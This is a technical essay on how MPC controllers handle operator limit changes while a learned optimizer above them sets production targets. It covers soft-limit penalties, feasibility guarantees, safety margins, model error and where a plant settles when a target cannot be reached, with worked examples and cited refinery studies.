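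The effect of switching off the learned optimizer is less obvious, because the MPC still needs targets from somewhere. It might keep the last ones, which would hold the example plant at (25, 20). This is harmless until conditions change. For example, a plant that stores its product and is running hard on cheap electricity would keep running hard after the price rises. If the MPC in the example plant instead falls back on a target calculation that maximises production, u1 rises from 10 to 12, and the plant speeds up even if the operator switched off the learned layer to calm it down.

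*Human-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a supervisory MPC with modes that don't fit neatly into the table. In one, the operator controls some outputs and the MPC controls the others, with its model matrices modified to match the division. In another, both contribute to the same decision, and a tuning parameter sets how much weight the operator's suggestion receives. An operator with a vibrating pump would want a limit, but a weighted suggestion is closer to a target than to a limit because the MPC can trade it off against other objectives.

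### What the optimizer can find out

After the operator's cut, the optimizer keeps sending a production target of 25, although the limits allow only 20.5. The MPC reports no fault, because its optimization has a solution, the plant is within every limit, and u2 moves freely. The conflict between the layers shows up only when someone compares the requested target with the one the MPC has calculated.

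A learned policy can respond only to its inputs. In the air-separation study, those inputs did not include the limits, so a restriction would not have changed them until the plant itself changed. In the example plant, a policy that takes production as an input would eventually receive the figure of 20.5. But a fouled heat exchanger could produce the same figure, as could a plant still moving toward its last target. The policy can't distinguish these cases from production measurements alone, and the sensible response to each is different.

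Some refineries, such as Big West, let operators enter constraints directly in the learned controller. When an operator does so, the upper layer has the information. If there is also an MPC underneath, the two systems hold separate limits unless software copies them across. An operator in a hurry will probably change the limits only in the system closest to the problem.

Even a complete list of limits would need some interpretation, because a changed limit doesn't always mean that operators object to what the controller is doing. PTQ (2022) describes a refinery where planners set a total feed-rate target each week, and operators carry it out by slowly moving the upper feed limit in the APC until the unit reaches the planned rate. Because operators there use the limit to give the controller its target, a learned optimizer trained to treat every limit change as temporary would handle these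 changes incorrectly.

### Two days of limits at a refinery

The most detailed public comparison of documented limits with those operators used comes from a catalytic cracking unit at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) uses 48 hours of hourly data from the unit. The unit has a conventional Honeywell MPC with 47 variables and no learned layer, so the study is evidence about how operators use limits, but not direct evidence about how a learned policy would respond.

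The controller's technical documentation specifies an ideal value for each limit. Operators sometimes set a different value, usually a tighter one, to handle a disturbance or to steady part of the process, and are supposed to restore the documented value afterwards. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025), a poster on the same refinery, mentions that operators also loosen some limits.

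Vargan and colleagues built a steady-state copy of the controller's optimization, solved it with the operators' limits in place, and estimated the cost of each limit in two ways. The quicker way is to read the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which comes with the solution but is strictly accurate only for a tiny change in the limit. The slower way is to restore one limit to its documented value, solve the problem again, and divide the change in cost by the change in the limit.

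They show the full results for one hour, when eight of the unit's 58 limits on controlled and manipulated variables were binding. They set one aside because its variable had already passed its soft limit. Four of the remaining seven were at their documented values, so the controller was doing what its designers intended. Operators had tightened the other three, all upper limits on controlled variables. The figures below use the slower method, and the last column multiplies the cost per unit by the size of the change.

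| Controlled variable | Documented limit | Operators' limit | Cost per unit | Cost of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV 20 | 369 | 368 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| CV 8 | 326 | 316 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| CV 1 | 195 | 191.5 | 93.2 | 326 |

The operators restored the limit on CV 20 after 12 hours, and Vargan and colleagues recommend a closer look at the other two limits. The calculation covers the cost of a limit but not the reason for it, and they don't report why the operators changed any of the three. An engineer would need to know that before restoring the documented values.

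The study's priority list ranks limits by cost per unit, which puts CV 20 level with CV 8. The last column seems more useful for deciding what to investigate, and by that measure the limit on CV 8 cost ten times as much as the one on CV 20. Ranking by cost per unit also treats one degree and one cubic metre per hour as comparable, although they are different engineering units. Siang and O'Connor raise this problem about shadow prices in general.

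The figures come from the controller's cost function, which includes penalties for breaking soft limits, so they are not amounts of money, although the study discusses them as lost profit. Two different variables each have a cost of exactly 9,999 per unit, which suggests that a penalty weight, rather than the value of the product, determines at least some of the figures. The study therefore shows which of the operators' limits were holding the plant back, but gives only a rough idea of how much that mattered.

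The quick method and the slow one ranked the limits in the same order at every point in the 48 hours, and the refinery now uses the tool. Vargan and colleagues conclude that the structure of the best solution rarely changes much when operators tighten limits carefully. This is compatible with Siang and O'Connor's warning about minor changes to a limit, despite a slight tension between them. The changes at Slovnaft were about 3% or less, much smaller than cutting a pump from 12 to 7, and the cost function had squared terms, which make sudden jumps less likely.

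### Why operators narrow limits

Operators impose many restrictions because of faulty instruments or unusual local conditions, but they impose others in response to the controller itself. Perry (2019), in *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*, writes from experience as a control engineer at Chevron Phillips that when operators clamp a manipulated variable to prevent poor control, the cause is more often a fault in the design or the model, such as a missing or inaccurate relationship between two variables, than poor tuning. On that view, such a clamp is useful evidence that the model is wrong, and an optimizer that works around the clamp does not use that evidence.

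*Switching off* gives a similar list, drawn from Boder's long career as a control consultant. The controller may lack a constraint the operators care about, or its model may have become less accurate since the original plant test. It may also be working correctly but making a combination of moves the operators dislike. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves.

MPC also removes the "safety cushion" that operators keep between the plant and its real constraints, according to McCormick of the systems integrator Mick Automation, quoted in *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012). McCormick adds that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move each variable once MPC does it for them, and that MPC isn't designed for abnormal situations. If that is right, operators have to take over in the conditions they have the least practice with, and it would not be surprising if they tightened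 a few limits beforehand.

Staff can also forget to restore the old limits once the reason for changing them has passed. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that each variable left clamped by mistake can take away one of the controller's degrees of freedom. The controller then has to use the remaining variables, which may include the feed rate.

Boder describes a refinery that called him in to look at an optimizer that ran above several controllers on a catalytic cracker and its distillation columns. Somebody had switched the optimizer off and left it off for quite a while. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the limits on the flows, temperatures and pressures underneath, along with many of the limits on product quality and equipment, so the optimizer had almost nothing left to optimize. Each of those changes was a partial override, and together they had disabled the upper layer without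 anyone deciding to do so. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers. The optimizer was a conventional one, but a learned optimizer would have had just as little room.

### Why operators switch the controller off

An operator who can't explain one of the controller's moves may turn the whole controller off. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who do this whenever they don't understand the MPC, and who may leave it off for the rest of the shift. They also describe the opposite reaction, where operators hand all responsibility to the MPC and blame it for every problem. Siang and O'Connor note that to answer a typical control room question, such as why the controller is cutting the feed rate, staff often have to search large tables of numbers.

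Those tables have long been a known problem. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues analysed the work of MPC operators in *The MPC elucidator* (2002) and found that displays with numbers spread over several pages did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control. They designed a replacement, but about two decades later Elnawawi and colleagues found many of the same problems in commercial packages.

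Operators are more likely to turn off an entire controller when it is large. Boder writes that when something goes wrong in a large controller, operators don't always isolate the fault and keep the rest running. Forbes and colleagues add that removing a few variables from a large MPC is more likely to cause unexpected moves, because the controller optimizes again with what remains. So an operator who tries a partial override and then sees a distant valve move unexpectedly has some reason to turn everything off. Both sources see advantages in several smaller controllers, which people can understand and switch off separately. However, a small controller can't coordinate as much of the plant.

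Figures on how often controllers are off are old and hard to interpret. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites an average uptime of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants. Its author was an executive at Matrikon, a control-software company with a commercial interest in the maintenance problems the article describes. Uptime also doesn't capture partial overrides, which matter most here, because a controller with nearly every variable clamped still counts as running. The article mentions controllers that deliver little benefit because operators have "pinched in" the limits too far.

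One remedy is to let operators change fewer limits. Boder reports that a few sites lock most of them, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. This prevents gradual clamping, and engineers have to deal with the cause when an operator switches the controller off. Most plants give operators more freedom, which lets good operators use what they know about the unit. For the vibrating pump, a locked limit on u1 would force the operator to choose between manual mode and no MPC, both of which give up more automatic control than a limit of 7.

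Nearly all of this evidence comes from engineers and consultants, who see the controllers that have gone wrong. Controlled experiments with operators would help show how often a restriction reflects a real fault and how often it reflects a misunderstanding. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) describes equipment for such experiments at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Operators supervise a simulated plant with two reactors, a separator and a recycle stream. High temperatures turn the desired product into an unwanted one, so the MPC controls the composition by sending temperature setpoints to ordinary loops. The experimenters can introduce disturbances and equipment failures while the software records every keystroke, mouse movement and click, and they can add eye tracking or brain recordings. The conference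 abstract gives no results.

Another group at the same institute worked on explaining the controller's moves. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, trained a neural network to imitate an MPC on a simulated reactor, then calculated how much each input contributed to its moves. When the feed concentration changed, the method correctly gave feed concentration the largest share. However, the reactor had only one manipulated variable and no operators took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would stop operators from switching the controller off.

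## The argument that MPC keeps an override safe, premise by premise

An operator who lowers the pump limit to 7 relies on the MPC to hold that limit whatever targets the learned optimizer sends. The strongest argument for relying on it has five premises:

1. The operator's limit sits in the layer that has the last word over the plant.
2. That layer enforces the limit strictly.
3. The MPC's optimization problem stays solvable whatever target arrives.
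4. The MPC's model predicts the limited variable well enough.
5. The limits cover what the operator fears.

Therefore no target can do harm.

The argument is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the neural network. Even if the policy was trained on poor data or never encountered a restricted pump, according to the argument this can reduce only production, not safety. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true of a real plant.

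### Which layer has the last word

The production target of 25 is a number in the MPC's objective, while the pump limit is a constraint. Raising the target to 250 therefore changes how the MPC ranks the permitted moves but doesn't permit any new ones.

A learned policy without an MPC has no equivalent. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge for process control. One approach penalises the policy for breaking a limit and raises the penalty's weight during training while breaches continue. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tried this on a simulated heat pump in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* and noted that it enforces the limits on average over the disturbances. This does not assure an operator dealing with a vibrating pump that the limits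 will hold at that moment.

The premise is false if something writes to the plant after the MPC or bypasses it, as in the parallel design or a refinery where the learned controller writes directly to the single loops. It is also false if the operator's new limit never reaches the MPC. This is the easiest premise to check because engineers can settle all of this in advance by tracing which programs can write to each setpoint.

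A smaller gap remains below the MPC, because the MPC caps the flow loop's setpoint, not the flow itself. If the supply pressure jumps, the flow can briefly pass 7 before the loop has closed the valve. An operator who can't tolerate even a few seconds of excess flow also needs a restriction on the valve.

### Soft limits and exact penalties

In commercial packages the pump limit is hard, because u1 is a manipulated variable, while the temperature limit may be soft. *A survey of guaranteeing feasibility and stability in MPC during target changes* (Dughman and Rossiter) describes the same convention in the research literature. So the premise that MPC strictly enforces its limits often holds for the pump but not for the temperature.

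Even the pump's limit isn't guaranteed to hold. In *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, Afonso and Galvão distinguish physical limits, such as a valve that can't open beyond 100%, from operating limits, which the operator sets and which are usually tighter. The methods they review keep the physical limits and relax the operating ones when the optimization problem has no solution. One of these methods also relaxes operating limits on the manipulated variables, following a list of priorities. A limit of 7 on a pump that can physically deliver 12 is an operating limit, so a controller built this way could let the pump exceed it.

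Designers have good reasons for softening limits on controlled variables, or outputs. The MathWorks support answer *How can I constrain the output variables using an MPC controller?* (2017) says that all output limits in MATLAB's MPC toolbox are soft by default and advises against hard ones, which could leave the optimization problem without a solution. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* says that hard output limits can also make the control loop unstable, and that engineers usually find the right degree of softening by trial and error.

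The example plant shows what this can mean after an override. The pump limit of 7 stays hard, but the temperature limit of 20 becomes soft, with a penalty of 6 for each unit above it. Writing s for the slack, the target calculation becomes:

minimise (y1 − 25)² + (y2 − 20)² + 6s

subject to y2 ≤ 20 + s, s ≥ 0 and u1 ≤ 7, with the model and the other limits as before.

At the temperature limit of 20, the plant makes 20.5, which is 4.5 short of the target. Letting the temperature rise slightly above the limit allows u2 to rise half as much, which increases production. Near the limit, each extra unit of temperature reduces the squared production gap by 4.5 but adds a penalty of 6, so the MPC holds the temperature at exactly 20.

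Now suppose the learned optimizer raises its production target to 30 and the operator changes nothing. The gap at the limit and the gain from each unit of extra temperature both grow to 9.5. The penalty is still 6, and the MPC moves past the limit to u = (7, 7.2), with production at 21.2 and temperature at 21.4. There the gain has fallen to 8.8, which equals the penalty of 6 plus 2.8 for overshooting the temperature target.

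| Production target | Penalty needed to hold the temperature limit | Production with a penalty of 6 | Temperature with a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| 35 | 14.5 | 22.2 | 23.4 |

Whether a soft limit holds therefore depends on the target the upper layer sets. In the example, the penalty of 6 enforces the limit for production targets up to 26.5, and each further unit of target raises the temperature by 0.4. If 21.4 is a harmful temperature, this is a counterexample to the claim that no target can do harm.

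A penalty proportional to the slack is exact when its weight is at least the limit's shadow price, measured in the MPC's own tracking objective. The soft problem then has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) gives this condition for general optimal control problems, and MPC researchers have studied it since at least *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000).

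The override itself can raise the shadow price. With the pump limit at 12, the plant can make 28 without overheating, so a production target of 30 requires a penalty of only 2. Cutting the pump limit to 7 raises the required penalty to 9.5. An engineer who tested the penalty of 6 on the unrestricted plant would have found it adequate for every target up to 34, but after the override it is too small to keep the temperature within its limit at a target of 30.

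Many controllers penalise the square of the slack instead, which gives a well-behaved optimization problem. The cost function in MathWorks' toolbox documentation has this form. A squared penalty is almost zero for a very small breach, so allowing a small breach always improves the overall objective. With a weight of 6 on the squared slack and the original target of 25, the example plant settles at a temperature of 20.31. A weight of 60 gives 20.04 and a weight of 600 gives 20.004. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* that, in general, no finite weight is exact if the limit has a nonzero shadow price, and that the breach shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the weight.

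A defender of the argument can reply that an engineer only has to choose a large enough weight, which is mostly right. If software caps the production target at 30 and the temperature target stays at 20, a proportional penalty of 20 keeps the example plant within its temperature limit for every pump limit from 0 to 12. The cap matters as much as the weight, because without it a high enough target would overcome the penalty whatever the weight.

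Finding that weight is harder on a real plant. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) says the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over every state from which the problem has a solution. But engineers don't always have an explicit description of those states, and searching over them is itself a difficult optimization. The paper advises making the weight as large as possible without causing numerical problems. In simulated driving with several tiers of rules, Hajieghrary and colleagues found that no single set of weights stayed valid throughout an episode, and that a set valid at one instant was typically invalid by the next. Their test was stricter than an operator needs, because the weights had to reproduce a whole ranking of rules, but it suggests that one successful check is weak evidence that a weight will stay valid.

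The weight can matter more than the control algorithm. Liebeskind and colleagues controlled a simulated house in Brussels with an MPC and two kinds of reinforcement learner. They tested twelve penalty weights between 0.02 and 2 for breaches of the comfort limits, and most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. At the largest weight, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use, while the choice between soft and hard limits changed it by 7 to 33%. An operator who changes a limit normally sees its value but not its weight, so two limits that look the same on the screen can offer very different protection.

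### Keeping the problem solvable for any target

If an MPC's optimization problem has no solution, the MPC has no move to send, and another controller has to take over. Designers therefore aim for recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution in one cycle and the controller applies the first move of that solution, the problem will also have a solution in the next cycle.

In the textbook form of MPC, this property can fail when the target changes. That form requires the plan to end at the target, or in a small region around it, because the proof of stability depends on where the plan ends. Suppose u1 is at 7, can change by at most 0.5 per cycle, and has to reach 10 for a new target. A plan of five cycles gets u1 only to 9.5, so the problem has no solution, although the plant could reach the target in six cycles. If the plant cannot reach the target at all, the problem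 has no solution however long the plan is.

Dughman and Rossiter note that controllers without this end condition often avoid the problem but have weaker stability guarantees. Commercial packages deal with it by calculating the targets before running the dynamic optimization.

MPC with an artificial reference combines the two steps. The controller chooses a substitute target at the same time as it plans its moves, and the optimization has roughly this form:

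minimise (distance of the plan from the substitute) + (distance of the substitute from the requested target)

subject to the model, the limits, the substitute being a steady state within the limits, and the plan ending at the substitute.

The requested target appears only in the objective and not in any constraint, so no request can make the problem unsolvable. The guarantee in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (Krupa, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) rests on this fact. In the case with the slow pump, the MPC can choose a substitute target that needs u1 = 9.5, start moving, and choose the real target one cycle later. After the override, it moves toward a production of 20.5 at a temperature of 20, as it did with the separate target calculation.

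Krupa and colleagues also state that the plant stays within its limits and converges to the attainable steady state closest to the request, if the model is exact and the problem had a solution at the start. The substitute has to sit slightly inside the limits, but the gap can be as small as the designer likes. The plant may take a less direct path to a reachable target than under ordinary MPC, but a suitable choice of the second distance prevents this.

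These guarantees apply to targets that stay constant between changes, but a learned policy may send a new target every few minutes. *Model Predictive Control for Tracking Bounded References With Arbitrary Dynamics* (2025) extends the idea to targets that move in any way within bounds. The end condition is then harder to design, but the optimization problem stays solvable when the target suddenly changes.

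A reference governor does a similar job outside the MPC. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) describes it as a unit that adjusts a requested target before passing it to the controller below, so that the limits hold. The simplest kind moves its current target v part of the way towards the request r:

new v = v + k(r − v), with k between 0 and 1

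The governor uses the largest k for which the predicted response stays within the limits. Suppose the example plant is at u = (6, 4), with a production of 16 and a temperature of 14, when the optimizer requests a production of 25 and a temperature of 20 with the pump limited to 7. If we consider only steady states, the governor can go a quarter of the way, to a production of 18.25 and a temperature of 15.5, where the pump reaches its limit. An artificial reference would get the plant to a production of 20.5 and a temperature of 20, because it can be any permitted point, not just one on the straight line from the current point to the requested one. More flexible versions of the governor, called command governors, can do the same.

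Engineers can add a governor without replacing the existing MPC, which is an advantage in an old plant. But the governor needs its own copy of the limits. If its copy of the pump limit is still 12, it passes (25, 20) to the MPC unchanged, and the MPC has to handle the request alone.

Even if the MPC finds a solution in every cycle, the two layers together may be unstable. Vermillion, Menezes and Kolmanovsky (2013), in *Stable Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Using an Inner Loop Reference Model*, explain that earlier proofs relied on the lower layer settling completely between the upper layer's decisions. Their own proof doesn't need this, but it restricts how much each layer's plan may change from one cycle to the next. A learned policy that sends targets every few minutes to a unit that takes hours to settle doesn't automatically meet either condition. The MPC could keep the plant within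 every limit while the plant swings back and forth between them. Restricting how fast the targets may move is a simple precaution, but it doesn't guarantee stability.

### A limit that tightens suddenly

All of these guarantees allow the target to change and assume that the limits stay fixed. An override does the reverse.

Suppose the plant is running at a temperature of 20 and the operator lowers the temperature limit to 18. The temperature can't fall by two units within a minute, so no plan satisfies the new limit from the next cycle onwards. If the limit is hard, the optimization problem has no solution. An artificial reference doesn't help, because it changes the target and not the plant's current temperature. A new limit on a manipulated variable can also leave the problem without a solution. If u1 is at 10 and can move by only 0.5 per cycle, it takes six cycles to reach 7, and until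 then a hard upper limit of 7 conflicts with a hard rate limit.

*A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n³) Time Complexity* (2025) works through such a case for a model of an experimental fighter aircraft. One output has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 but starts at 5, so the problem with hard limits has no solution. The controller switches to soft limits, with a penalty weight of 1,000 on the outputs and 10,000 on the inputs. The aircraft's pitch angle first moves away from its target and starts to follow it only after the other output is back within bounds. The inputs never pass their physical limits. An operator who had tightened a limit would want the controller to act in this order, bringing the output back within the limit first and returning to the optimizer's target later.

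How the plant gets back inside the limit is a design choice. Afonso and Galvão compare two methods on a simulated vehicle that starts at position 1.5, outside its allowed range of −0.5 to 0.5. One ignores the position and speed limits for the shortest possible time and then enforces them fully. The other uses soft limits throughout. The first method brought the vehicle back inside the limits sooner, but Afonso and Galvão warn that it can allow large breaches in the meantime. Lower penalty weights made the soft version behave more like a controller with no limits.

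The best reply to the objection is that exact penalties already cover this case. The MPC enforces the limit where a solution exists and otherwise, if the weight is large enough, comes close to the smallest breach it can manage. That is a sensible way to run a plant, and I think few operators would ask for more, but it is weaker than the strict enforcement the argument started with, because the limit holds only once the plant has had time to reach it. Software could instead lower the limit in steps that the plant can follow, which keeps the problem solvable with hard limits but delays the protection. An operator who needs the flow down within seconds should probably close the valve by hand.

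### Model error and safety margins

The quality of the model hardly matters for the pump limit, because the MPC sets u1 directly and doesn't need a prediction to keep it at or below 7. It matters a great deal for the temperature, because the MPC can act only on the temperature its model predicts. Reiter and colleagues write in their survey that MPC's guarantee is relative to a particular model of the environment. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) also warns that soft limits on the model's undisturbed predictions don't guarantee that a plant with disturbances will stay within those limits.

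An override can expose a model error that the controller had already corrected for. Suppose again that the true effect of u2 on temperature is 2.2 while the model uses 2. Before the override, the bias correction has brought the plant to about u = (10.29, 4.41), with the real temperature at 20 and a bias of 0.88. The operator then cuts the pump to 7. The MPC raises u2 to 6.06, where its corrected model predicts a temperature of 20. The real temperature rises to 20.33, because the model's error grows with u2 and the bias was estimated at a lower u2. In this simple case, later corrections bring the plant back to its limit, but until then the temperature is too high even though no target has changed.

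The usual remedy is to give the controller a tighter limit than the real one, a safety margin that control engineers call back-off. If the controller's limit is 19.5 from the start, the same override takes the real temperature to 19.84. The margin reduces production by about 0.23 units once the plant has settled at the restricted pump flow.

In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025) measured how well margins work. They ran an MPC with an artificial reference and soft limits on a Siemens industrial controller, connected to a computer that simulated a chemical reactor. The MPC used a linear model, although the simulated reactor was nonlinear. The reactor had to stay at or below 117 °C and meet minimums for product concentration and production rate. Each run lasted about two hours, with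 a wandering feed temperature and one random change of targets.

Without margins, 96.9% of 1,156 runs had no violation. Tripling the penalty weight didn't change that figure, but it raised the maximum number of solver iterations per cycle from about 180 to about 640, excluding the few worst runs. Margins of 1.5 °C on temperature, 0.08 moles per litre on concentration and 20 moles per hour on production raised the share of runs without a violation to 99.5%, and a temperature margin of 3 °C raised it to 99.8%. A fresh set of 1,000 runs gave similar results. Most of the violations therefore seem to have come from differences between the model and the reactor, which a heavier penalty can't fix.

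This is the best evidence for the safety argument, since the targets were random and some were unreachable. It also let the team guarantee statistically that, with the chosen margins, a new run has at least a 97% chance of scoring no more than 0.0045 on their measure of violations, compared with about 6.7 without margins. But the guarantee covers only new runs that resemble the tested ones, and the limits stayed the same in all of those, with no new restrictions on the coolant or the feed partway through. Extending the guarantee to overrides would require tests with random limit changes, which looks straightforward in simulation.

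Robust MPC offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on sampling. An engineer assumes a bound on the disturbances, and the controller plans with limits tighter than the plant's true limits, so that the plant stays within the true limits for any disturbance within the bound. Krupa and colleagues describe a version with an artificial reference. The guarantee no longer applies if a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, and Gracia and colleagues note that worst-case bounds can make a controller too cautious.

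Margins also make some targets unreachable. In one of the reactor runs, the product concentration fell short of its target with margins. Without them it reached the target, but the run broke limits along the way. An operator's caution can add to the problem. If the pump is safe up to 8, the operator enters 7 to be careful, and an engineer subtracts a further margin in the software, the pump is restricted twice. The learned optimizer's targets are then even less likely to be reached.

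### A noise that no sensor reports

Suppose the operator cut the pump to 7 after hearing a noise from it. The pump has no vibration sensor. The operator is worried that a bearing is failing, and limits the flow because that is what they can restrict. Gracia and colleagues list a mismatch between the controller's limits and the plant's true limits as one reason an MPC can violate the true limits. Their margins can help when both limits apply to the same variable, but not when the controller has no variable for the thing that might break.

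The MPC treats a flow of 7 as permitted, so with the production target at 25 it holds the pump at exactly 7 for as long as the limit stays there. An operator who set the limit expecting the pump to rarely reach it has instead chosen the pump's operating point. Changes in speed may also damage the bearing more than high flow does, in which case a steady flow of 9 could do less harm than one that moves between 5 and 7 whenever a new target arrives.

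The operator may also have blamed the wrong pump. Sound travels along pipes and frames, so the noise could come from the neighbouring pump that supplies u2. In that case, the effect of the override depends on the optimizer's target. With the current target of (25, 20), the MPC responds to the override by raising u2 from 5 to 6.5, so the faulty pump runs 30% harder. If the optimizer instead requested a production of 16 at a temperature of 14, u2 would fall to 4. Both outcomes are within the controller's limits.

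Something similar can happen when a requirement is known but no one has given it to the MPC. In the air-separation study, for example, the tank ended the day at the wrong level.

The defender can fairly reply that no form of control protects against a danger nobody has described. An operator who sets the first pump's valve by hand also controls only its flow, and the MPC would raise u2 in response to that as well. Operators can describe more of the dangers they fear by adding an upper limit on u2 or a limit on how fast u1 may change. Many plants also have shutdown systems that work independently of the MPC, though these too need a sensor for whatever is going wrong.

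This reply shows that the MPC is no worse than the alternatives at enforcing a limit, but not that the source of the targets is irrelevant. A shift supervisor who chooses the production target and has heard about the noise can request less than the limits allow until a mechanic has checked both pumps. The learned optimizer receives no input about the noise, so it keeps requesting 25.

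## Where the plant settles when a target cannot be reached

With the pump limited to 7, the MPC settles at a production of 20.5 instead of the requested 25. This result is acceptable because the temperature is on target and production is as high as the limits allow. Under other overrides, the plant can stay within every limit but still settle at an operating point that neither the optimizer nor the operator chose.

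### Why one restriction is often enough

Holding two controlled variables at chosen values generally takes two manipulated variables that are free to move. If the operator clamps u1 at exactly 7 in the example plant, only u2 can move. The plant can then settle only on the line where the temperature equals twice the production minus 21. The target (25, 20) isn't on that line, and neither are most other pairs the optimizer could send.

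An upper limit restricts the plant less than a clamp does because it leaves a whole region of steady states available. But a profitable target usually lies on the edge of the permitted region, so a new limit on a heavily used variable will often make the target unreachable. A large controller may have more manipulated variables than targets, in which case it can compensate for a restriction by moving another variable.

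Engineers sometimes set unreachable targets on purpose. Willersrud, Imsland and colleagues studied this for an offshore oil and gas facility, where setting the oil production target higher than the plant can reach makes the MPC produce as much as the limits allow. This works well for a single quantity that is always worth increasing. When two targets compete, such as production and temperature, the MPC must also trade one off against the other.

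### The nearest point and the most profitable one

Suppose demand is low and the optimizer requests a production of 16 at a temperature of 14, which needs u = (6, 4). The operator then cuts the pump limit to 4. With equal weights, the target calculation becomes:

minimise (u2 − 8)² + (2u2 − 10)²

The solution raises u2 from 4 to 5.6, and the plant settles at a production of 13.6 and a temperature of 15.2. The operator's limit holds, but the plant now runs hotter than before, even though the optimizer's target was 14 and the operator only restricted a pump.

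Whether this is a good compromise depends on prices, which this calculation doesn't include. Suppose each unit of missing production costs 3, and each unit of temperature above 14 costs either 1 or 2, depending on the price of fuel.

| u2 | Production | Temperature | Loss with cheap fuel | Loss with expensive fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 5.6 (nearest point) | 13.6 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
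| 8 | 16 | 20 | 6 | 12 |

The plant should run hot and fill the whole order when fuel is cheap, but hold the temperature and accept a larger shortfall when fuel is expensive. The point nearest the target is not the best choice in either case.

A target specifies the best operating point but not how quickly profit falls in each direction around it, so the MPC's weights have to substitute for that information. Quadrupling the production weight would move the nearest point to a production of 14.5 and a temperature of 17. An engineer who chose the weights for smooth tracking has therefore also chosen, perhaps without noticing, what the plant loses during an override. The same applies to MPC with an artificial reference, including the version by Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008).

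How the plant moves to that steady state is a separate choice. Controllers usually penalise distance from the attainable target. In *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (2008), Rawlings and colleagues instead penalise distance from the original target, while still bringing the plant to the best attainable steady state. They prove that this steady state is stable if the model is exact, and give two examples where their controller performs better than the usual kind.

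The paper's method measures error from the original request, which makes production slow to fall and quick to rise. After the pump override, production has to fall from the requested 25 to 20.5. The usual controller measures error from 20.5, so when production reaches 22 on the way down, it plans to remove an error of 1.5. Measured from 25, the error is 3 at 22 and 4.5 at 20.5, so the controller lowers production more slowly. If production dips to 19, the error grows to 6, and the controller raises production quickly.

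This is good for profit when the request points in the profitable direction, but it may suit the operator less. The controller still obeys all the limits, but it delays the slowdown as much as they allow, so an operator who wants production to fall quickly has to enter that as a limit too.

Some plants, such as those that follow hourly electricity prices, have no single steady state worth aiming for, so the steady state nearest to an unreachable target may be the wrong thing to look for. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) builds the end condition of the MPC's plan from a given control policy instead of a steady state, and guarantees performance relative to that policy.

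### When the MPC settles at the wrong point

So far the MPC has found the nearest attainable point correctly. Shead, Muske and Rossiter (2008), in *Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target*, show that with a wrong model it can settle somewhere else and stay there. In their example the plant's steady states follow:

y1 = 6u1 − 4u2

y2 = −4u1 + 6u2

The controller's model has different gains:

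y1 = 12.5u1 − 7.5u2

y2 = 2.5u1 + 2.5u2

Both manipulated variables must stay between −3 and 3, the outputs have no limits, and the unreachable target is (−10, 50). Shead and colleagues chose a badly wrong model to make the effect easy to see. Its worst error is that raising u1 lowers y2 in the plant but raises it in the model.

The target calculation pushes u2 to its upper limit of 3 whichever set of gains it uses, which leaves only u1 to choose. At the best value of u1, a slight change in either direction brings the outputs no closer to the target. As an equation, with g1 and g2 for the effects of u1 on y1 and y2:

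g1(y1 + 10) + g2(y2 − 50) = 0

Solving with the plant's own gains, g1 = 6 and g2 = −4, gives u1 = −2.2 and outputs of about (−25.4, 26.9). These outputs are the true nearest point to the target, at a distance of 28.

The MPC solves the same equation using the model's gains, 12.5 and 2.5, and measured outputs from the real plant. It settles at u1 = 1.6, with outputs of about (−2.3, 11.5). These outputs are 39 from the target, about 40% further than necessary. This calculation agrees with the paper's description of its simulation, in which u2 stays at its upper limit and u1 moves the plant in the opposite direction from the model.

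Lowering u1 slightly from 1.6 would bring both of the plant's outputs closer to their targets. The MPC's model, however, predicts that the same change would move y2 away from its target, exactly cancelling the improvement in y1, so the MPC keeps u1 at 1.6.

The bias correction in MPC doesn't help when a target is unreachable, even though it provides the integral action that normally removes lasting errors. It corrects the model's predictions but not its gains. Matching the measurements is enough for a reachable target, because the controller can keep adjusting until the error is zero. If the target is unreachable, some error always remains, and the controller needs the right gains to calculate which move would reduce it.

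The example is an extreme case of this. At u = (1.6, 3), the uncorrected model happens to predict both outputs exactly, even though its gains are wrong. The bias is zero, so an engineer who judged the model by its prediction error would find nothing wrong with it.

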